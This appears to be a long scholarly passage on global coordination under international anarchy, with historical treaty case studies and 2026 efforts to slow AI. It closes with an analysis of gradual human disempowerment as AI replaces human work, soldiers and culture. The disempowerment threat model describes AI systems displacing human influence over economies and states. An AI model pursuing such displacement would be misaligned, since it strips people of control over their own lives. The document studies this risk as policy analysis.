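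Governments have both overestimated and underestimated other states' hostility. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance, to a law against burglary, which need worry only burglars. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. In the 1930s, the British treated Hitler as someone with limited grievances that they could satisfy. Yet Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, even though they had no authority above them, just as Britain and Germany had none. We therefore can't predict from anarchy alone whether states will enter an arms race.

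### A world with one decision-maker

An authority above A and B could resolve this Prisoner's Dilemma by fining any state that races. A fine of 3 would make restraint the better choice for each state, whatever the other did. But the fine would have to be certain, and a state strong enough to ignore it would still have its original incentive to race.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could leave most decisions to local governments, as long as it could solve global coordination problems.

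Bostrom's definition includes a world in which everyone has come to accept the same values, or in which a single moral code enforces itself because its followers favour one another. Such a world would probably not have a decision-maker in the sense that civilizational control requires. If everyone followed a code that required them to shun anyone who questioned it, they might coordinate perfectly and still be unable to change course.

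No singleton exists today. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially those that involve vital national security interests. And people and states have a wide range of motives, including self-interest and, in a few cases, a willingness to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

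Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

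One of his examples is a more dangerous version of the Cold War. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find. If someone had invented an easy way to track submarines, and missile launches had also been hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived while the other was destroyed. Fear that the other was about to attack would then have given each side a strong reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a nuclear war.

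If a few individuals could make a disease that killed billions, a treaty among governments would not be enough. Each government would also have to stop every such group within its borders, and a single failure could endanger all the other countries. The semi-anarchic default condition therefore includes a lack of control inside states, which Waltz's idea of anarchy does not cover.

### Will a world state come anyway?

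Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to the long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Wendt (2003) goes further in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, arguing that a single world state is bound to form. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, although his argument doesn't depend on the date.

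Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state could leave countries their own armies, economies and local politics. But these countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also need a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. Wendt thinks the European Union was already not far from meeting these requirements within its region.

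Part of Wendt's argument starts from the security dilemma. States that fear one another try to build better weapons, and those that fall behind must catch up or risk destruction, so war tends to become more destructive. Borrowing from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Wendt compares states in the past to billiard balls and says nuclear missiles have made them more like eggs. If states can no longer protect their people, they have a reason to submit to a common power, as individuals do in Thomas Hobbes's account of why we need governments.

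Wendt admits that this isn't enough. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. And even if every state would be better off under a common power, they may distrust one another too much for any to disarm first, which is the problem A and B have in the Stag Hunt.

He therefore adds a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and groups want others to recognise them as having a legitimate standing of their own, and Wendt thinks they will keep struggling until they get it. In his view, this struggle gradually widens people's sense of who "we" are and moves the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

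The recognition argument may explain why some groups keep fighting when surrender would be safer, but it doesn't show that the struggle must end in one state. Many people who seek recognition want a country of their own. The number of independent states has roughly tripled since 1945, largely because colonies sought and won independence. Wendt could reply that these new states may later unite as equals, but they could also recognise one another and remain separate.

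Wendt compares this kind of development to the way a puppy grows into a dog unless disease or death prevents it. We know puppies become dogs because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen another planet's system of states develop. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) makes a different objection, that talk of inevitability distracts from the choices and conditions that could make a world state possible. This seems right, because even if the trend is real, a nuclear war could end it, and whether one happens depends partly on what people decide.

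Liberal scholars of international relations, such as Robert Keohane, think that states can cooperate without a world state. According to Wendt's summary, they expect institutions, trade and democracy to make peace more likely under anarchy, but only as long as those conditions last. Institutions can define cheating, make it easier to detect, and bring the same governments together year after year. Jervis describes how splitting one large bargain into many small ones can help, since each side then risks little at any one step and can stop if the other cheats.

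Assadi gives a local example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day. The fishers policed the rules themselves. But a fisher who cheated could take only part of someone's catch, while a state that cheats on an arms agreement might be able to conquer its neighbour.

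Even an honest agreement can break down because of its own terms. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. If they avoided war by giving that country 60% of the disputed land, the extra land could make it stronger still, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, as some economists have proposed for climate treaties. This would work only if the deposit were worth more than the land and both sides trusted whoever held it.

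The liberal view explains the present more convincingly than Wendt's, because states cooperate on many things without a common government. It gives less reason for confidence about the cases that worry Bostrom, where one failure could be disastrous and the temptation to cheat is strongest.

### Three ways out, and the chance that none appears

Assadi suggests three conditions that could allow humanity to choose its future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. A world government could ban practices that help one country at the expense of the rest. It might grow out of international bodies that gain the power to enforce their decisions, or come about through conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%. A similar spurt could make a country that already has 15% too powerful for anyone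 to resist.

Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a common government. Assadi thinks technology might help, for example through reliable lie detectors or machines that enforce treaties automatically. But technology can also help cheaters. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

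A strong enough defence would remove the need to coordinate. The sea protected the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until ships could reach them, so they could go on hunting and gathering while farmers took over most of the good land elsewhere.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability must be at least the probability that none of them holds. Assadi gives no figures, so the following are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that no world government will appear. Suppose that, without one, there is a 0.6 chance that strong coordination will fail as well, and that, without either, there is a 0.8 chance that defence will not be strong enough. Then:

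P(evolutionary future) ≥ 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336

So there is about a 34% chance that none of the conditions will hold. These figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI systems first. A 10% chance of either happening would lower the result to about 30%. For it to fall below 5% with the three conditions equally likely, each would need at least a 63% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being fairly confident that at least one such condition will hold.

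The figure for defence has the least evidence because it depends on weapons nobody has invented. But the weakest step is the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Uncontrolled competition might happen to produce a future that many people would have chosen, which wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. States might also agree on the few matters that make the most difference while competing over everything else. If the chance of an evolutionary future without the three conditions were only three in four, the 34% would fall to about 25%.

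The true figure could also be higher than 34%, because a world government might collapse or fail to use its power. Assadi adds that choosing a future requires knowing a lot about the long-run effects of our decisions, and none of his three conditions would guarantee that knowledge.

### What states can still do without a world authority

Under international anarchy, the world has no way to make a collective decision whenever it needs one, revise it when it goes wrong and enforce it on everyone. The United Nations Security Council comes closest. It can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, and the council has no army of its own, so it can't compel the states that would be the most dangerous if they broke the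 rules.

States can still make agreements, and some work well for decades. An agreement can give its members control over a particular outcome, such as whether a chemical gets into the air. But when circumstances change, the members have to negotiate again, and any powerful state can refuse to take part.

A few states can also dominate the rest. Bostrom says a superpower could in theory provide the protection he has in mind if it were strong enough to impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency. It could then decide for the whole world, perhaps reliably. But if other countries had no say in the plan, its government would have control, not humanity.

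## What humanity has decided on purpose, and what it has failed to decide

States have sometimes agreed on a goal for the whole world even though nobody could force them to. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people can use their governments to limit AI, as they already have with nuclear technology, environmental damage and the bioengineering of humans. If he is right about the past, the objection that humans have no control over their future is too sweeping. But people can credit a treaty with something that would have happened without it, and some attempts to decide for the world have failed completely.

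Chin and colleagues' definition of control suggests four questions about each case. Did some body set a goal for the world? Did it act? Did the intended result follow? Would that result have come about anyway? If a body set a goal and achieved it, and the result would not otherwise have happened, that is good evidence of control, though not proof, because a body can succeed once by luck.

### The ozone layer

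In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to give up CFCs almost entirely by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries phase out CFCs too.

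The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. According to the UN Environment Programme, they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without regulation of CFCs, in which production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This is probably too pessimistic, because the United States and a few other countries had already banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and people would surely have reacted once they began to get sunburned within minutes of going outside. But competing companies had little reason to give up CFCs on their own.

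There is also some evidence that this control was reliable. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions were falling again. The parties had noticed the rise and corrected it, which they could not have done if the treaty had succeeded only by luck.

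### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal a year later. The campaign had little money and made slow progress until WHO relaunched it in 1967. Smallpox was then spreading in more than thirty countries and killing about two million people a year. Health workers came to rely less on vaccinating whole populations and more on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared the world free of the disease on 8 May 1980.

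Smallpox would probably have declined anyway, since Europe and North America had already eliminated it through their own vaccination programmes. But it could have lingered for a very long time, as measles has. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, and the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year. Measles spreads more easily than smallpox, so the comparison isn't exact, but it's still hard to believe that smallpox would have disappeared by 1980 without a plan.

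### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. That November, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, declared that countries should not permit the cloning of human beings. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but only by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, because many governments wanted to allow research on cloned embryos. Neither declaration is binding, but many countries have passed laws against making cloned babies, and nobody has produced convincing evidence that a cloned baby exists.

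The declarations against human cloning are probably not what has prevented it. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had to transfer 79 embryos into 21 females to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would take such risks with women, and most people who want a child don't want a copy of themselves.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child can pass on. It is a better test because more people might want it, for example to spare their children a disease that runs in the family. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect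 them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In the five years after that, nobody announced another such birth. Dozens of governments had separately made much the same decision. That isn't quite a decision by the world, but it was deliberate and seems to have had an effect. The effect may not last, since by 2025 American start-ups had raised money to research editing embryos.

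### Nuclear and biological weapons

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, was meant to prevent this. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, while the five that had already tested them promised to work towards disarmament. 191 states have joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared but four more than the treaty recognises. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

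Many countries would not have built a bomb anyway. Some never wanted one, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their secret programmes, which looks more like a superpower's control over its allies than a decision by the world. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the total number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

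The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, has nearly as many parties but a worse record. It bans the weapons but has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet government had proposed eradicating smallpox, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that the programme had produced the virus by the tonne as a weapon.

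Even governments that kept their promise may not have given up much. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. The convention may have helped to make biological weapons shameful. No government now admits to having them, though nobody knows how many have them in secret.

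### The Baruch Plan and greenhouse gases

The United Nations had tried to control nuclear weapons much earlier, when only one country had them. On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy their bombs before setting up controls.

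The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Chin and colleagues count being unable to "come together" to choose goals as one way of losing control. Here ten of the twelve governments did choose a goal, but they couldn't achieve it without the Soviet Union. It is hard to say whether better terms would have helped. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have meant to let inspectors in, while the Americans went on testing their own bombs during the talks.

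Governments agreed on a goal for climate change in 1992, when they adopted a UN convention to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The convention has 198 parties, as many as the Montreal Protocol. Carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii rose from about 356 parts per million in 1992 to about 425 in 2024. The Global Carbon Project estimates that yearly emissions from fossil fuels rose from less than 23 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025.

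The parties have had influence over this goal, but not control. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with estimates of more than 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Some of that improvement came from cheap solar power. German subsidies created a large market for solar panels, Chinese factories then mass-produced them, and prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. The Germans who voted for the subsidies hoped for something like this, but probably few of them expected it to happen so fast.

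### What the successes have in common

People who compare these cases often say success was easier when there were few producers, a cheap substitute existed, others could check compliance, and those who held back lost little if a rival went ahead.

| | Few producers? | Cheap substitute? | Easy to check? | Small competitive loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Smallpox | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Yes | Yes |
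| Cloning and gene editing | No | Usually | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons since 1970 | Yes | For some allies | Mostly | No |
| Biological weapons | No | For nuclear powers | No | For most states |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Greenhouse gases | No | Not in 1992 | Mostly | No |

The explanation that best fits the record is that countries can agree to limits when accepting them brings little competitive loss. No country became weaker by getting rid of smallpox, and a country that bans cloned babies gives its rivals no advantage. Having few producers seems to matter less than one might expect, since the Baruch Plan failed even though only one country had the bomb. A small loss may not be enough when nobody can check compliance, since the Soviet government was able to secretly break its promise to give up biological weapons.

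This comparison may make the theory look stronger than it is, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. Success can also create the conditions that seem to explain it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected new regulation, and started again in 1986, when an agreement looked likely. If governments had waited for a cheap substitute before they acted, they might have waited much longer.

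Someone who looked only at the eradication of smallpox would greatly overestimate how reliably the world can eradicate a disease. WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned the goal in 1969. In 1988 it set out to eradicate polio by 2000 and missed that target.

Any list of treaties also leaves out everything that nobody tried to decide. No assembly voted on whether the world should have farming, cars, antibiotics or social media, yet changes like these have probably affected how people live more than all treaties combined. But successful restraint can also be hard to see. Governments banned the use of blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and few people now remember that they were a possibility. The record may also be biased towards success, because if nuclear restraint had failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to compare the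 cases.

The successes are also alike in that governments prevented or removed something in each case, whether a damaged atmosphere, a disease, or a way of making children. Like the striking train drivers, they exercised control through a veto. These cases show that some decisions have been made for the whole world, but they are much weaker evidence that humanity has chosen its overall direction.

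### Slowing down AI in late 2026

Governments and AI companies are now trying to decide how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei 2026). In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the use of AI to improve AI (Amodei 2026). He still thought that stopping or pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

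Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

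The effect on the world looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was a slight underestimate. On these figures, every seventeen days of delay postpone dangerous capabilities by only about one day. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's. Choosing when to train its own model therefore gave the company hardly any control over when somebody builds a dangerous one.

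Repeated delays could do more. Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

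The estimates also leave out the main way Amodei hopes to influence other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a safer practice, its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He may be partly right. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. But he has an obvious interest in believing that his company's example matters, and the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's promise led to the recommendation.

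That accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

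Congress could go further but has not yet done so. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

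Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues warn that this could be far too slow for AI. It would have been quick for the Montreal Protocol, because its parties had decades to repair the damage. A law can also bind only the companies under its jurisdiction, and Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate that agreement.

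Such an agreement would share some of the ozone treaty's advantages. A handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so Aguirre argues that governments could use the supply chain to verify and enforce a limit on computing power. He also proposes "Tool AI" as a substitute, meaning systems that may be very capable but do not combine great intelligence with broad abilities and the freedom to act alone. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. A country that held back might also fear losing its lead in business and war, and in that respect AI looks more like the bomb in 1946 than like CFCs.

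After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. But on 19 November, President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

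The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that this had "nothing to do with competition". If so, the agreement fits the historical pattern, since states find it easiest to give up what gives them little advantage over a rival. It would also be hard to check, because an inspector looking at a missile can't tell whether a person or a program will decide to launch it. Neither the incident channel nor this agreement limits how capable AI systems may become, and no body has yet set a global goal on that question.

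## What changes when humans are no longer the only agents inside these systems

The main reply to the no-control objection starts from the fact that, although nobody directs the world's markets, states or cultures, people made every decision in them until very recently. In 1914, a promise to involve humans in military decisions would have been pointless, because nobody else could make them. This dependence on people limited how far history could move away from what people need. People need food, so an economy that starved all its workers would stop. Soldiers can refuse to shoot. People also share a biology that makes nearly all of them care about some of the same things, such as safety and their children.

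Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove those limits. Disempowerment is a large loss of people's ability to affect what happens to them and to the world. It would be gradual if it came from many separate decisions to replace people with AI, without any AI seizing power. The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
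2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.
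6. If all the systems drift away from human needs together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well a system gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from what people do to steer a system, such as voting or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because these systems need people to run them.

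| | Explicit alignment | Implicit alignment | If AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, boycotts, strikes | Firms need workers, who spend their wages | Strikes lose their force and wages dry up |
| State | Votes, protests, lawsuits | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Rulers lose less by ignoring people |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need living people to spread them | Ideas can spread without helping anyone |

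The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that no single body was in control, but human preferences and decisions still did the most to shape what happened. When a system failed people badly enough, they could eventually replace it.

This answer concedes that humanity lacked control over civilization and so can't lose it, but people can still lose the protection that came from their usefulness. A farmhand who is fed well because the harvest depends on him doesn't control whether he gets dinner, and he can lose it if the farmer buys a machine that does his work.

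### When firms and governments stop needing people

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people can buy a coffee because someone pays them to work, and the café opens because its customers have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, the money now paid in wages would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

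Economists often reply that there is always more work to do, so people could still find jobs at some wage. Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, partly accepts this in his interview with Wiblin for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But he points out that firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, because they are too unreliable to be worth the trouble. Adults might one day seem just as unreliable compared with machines. Wiblin added that machines may eventually do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

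AI could displace workers gradually or suddenly, according to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines. Firms might replace people with machines a few at a time. But if some firms already employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI could put all the human firms out of business. Suppose a chair costs human firms $50 to make and machine firms $51. If slightly better AI cuts the machine firms' cost to $49, customers could leave the human firms within a year.

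The clearest example of what people could lose is a state that no longer needs them as taxpayers or soldiers. A government that still relies on taxpayers might raise $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on ordinary people's pay and spending. Strikes that halved their work and spending for a year would cost it $40 billion. Even a ruler who cared only about money would rather spend $20 billion on the better hospitals the strikers want.

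Now suppose AI companies come to pay $90 billion of the $100 billion and ordinary people only $10 billion. The same strikes would cost the government $5 billion, so the hospitals would no longer be worth the price. The government would also have less reason to pay for schools, since educated workers would add little to its income.

People might still threaten to overthrow the government, but that threat depends partly on who holds the guns. In August 1991, hardliners seized power in Moscow, and an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government had to find other officers, who obeyed. A ruler with reliable armed robots would need only a few technicians to obey,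 and better surveillance might let him arrest the organisers before a protest began.

### What oil states show

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work because they rely on income such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that states become less responsive to citizens when they don't need to tax them, but give no figures.

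Studies disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and several other factors. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income grew. Many oil states were already autocracies before they discovered oil.

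In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did seem to hinder democracy from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to receive the money. This timing fits the idea of implicit alignment quite well, because oil should free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only once he gets the revenue.

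People can lose political influence and still live decently. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman provide free schools and health care, and *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, is badly wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and employs most of those who work. Yet in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years, and Kuwaitis could do little about it. They live comfortably but have little political say, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by "relative" disempowerment. In "absolute" disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs.

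Gulf rulers may be generous partly because they still fear revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Bahrain's rulers relied more on force. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, but the government had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and Saudi troops came to support it against the protesters. Robots could give similar support to a ruler who had no ally nearby to send troops.

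Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Its voters control a fund worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for each of them. But Norway continued to tax its people heavily and to need their work. No oil state has stopped needing human labour altogether, so the comparison can show which way a state might move, but not how far.

### Ideas and values without human carriers

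The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members give up sex, numbered several thousand in nineteenth-century America. Only a handful remain, because the sect had to grow by winning converts or taking in other people's children. Kulveit and colleagues think a similar process has roughly limited how harmful cultures can become, since an idea that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems came to do most of the writing, recommending and discussing, a harmful idea could persist after the people it harmed were gone.

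Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so later models learned about Sydney from their training data. Even some other companies' models could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it persisted partly because models could easily reproduce it.

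*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because culture is where people get the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of volunteers from Facebook's and Instagram's usual feeds to chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The volunteers saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Three months may be too short for attitudes to shift, and an experiment on some users can't show what happens when everyone's feed changes.

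Human biology may also have limited how far values could change, which is why Garfinkel treated AI as a special concern. The kibbutzim, Israel's communal settlements, show how strong this limit can be. For decades, most of them had children sleep in children's houses, away from their parents. This suited the founders' ideals and freed mothers to work. But many parents still wanted their children at home, even though the founders' ideas had shaped almost everything about these communities. By the end of the 1990s, every kibbutz had given up the practice. An AI running the children's houses would not have wanted the children to live at home unless someone had trained it to.

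Hanson doubts that biology restrains people this much. He accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but expects that in the shorter run it will take on social roles close to those people have held. Today's systems partly support his view, since they learned from human writing and companies train them to behave in ways people like. But their resemblance to people depends on how companies train them, which competition could change, whereas parents will go on loving their children whether or not it is profitable. Hanson's view therefore seems reasonable for the next few years, and Garfinkel's more convincing over the longer run.

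### Usefulness without protection

Economies and states run entirely by humans still produced slavery and two world wars. Kulveit and colleagues admit this, but say that even the worst regimes depended on people, who kept some influence. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." They also say that systems that don't meet basic human needs eventually collapse.

People whose work is needed can still be treated very badly. Plantation owners in the Americas needed slaves for more than three hundred years and worked many of them to death. In Kuwait and other Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the state needs much less. Usefulness therefore protects people only if they can also withhold their work and are hard to replace.

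The Black Death killed perhaps half the people of England in the middle of the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but wages rose anyway because landowners competed for workers who could leave. In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of labour eventually tied peasants to the land, so scarcity harmed the peasants instead of helping them.

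The objection therefore shows that implicit alignment has been weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but losing it could still be harmful. Slaves in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, could burn the plantations and defeat Napoleon's army because the colony's wealth and defence depended on people. They could not have done so if the colony had run on machines.

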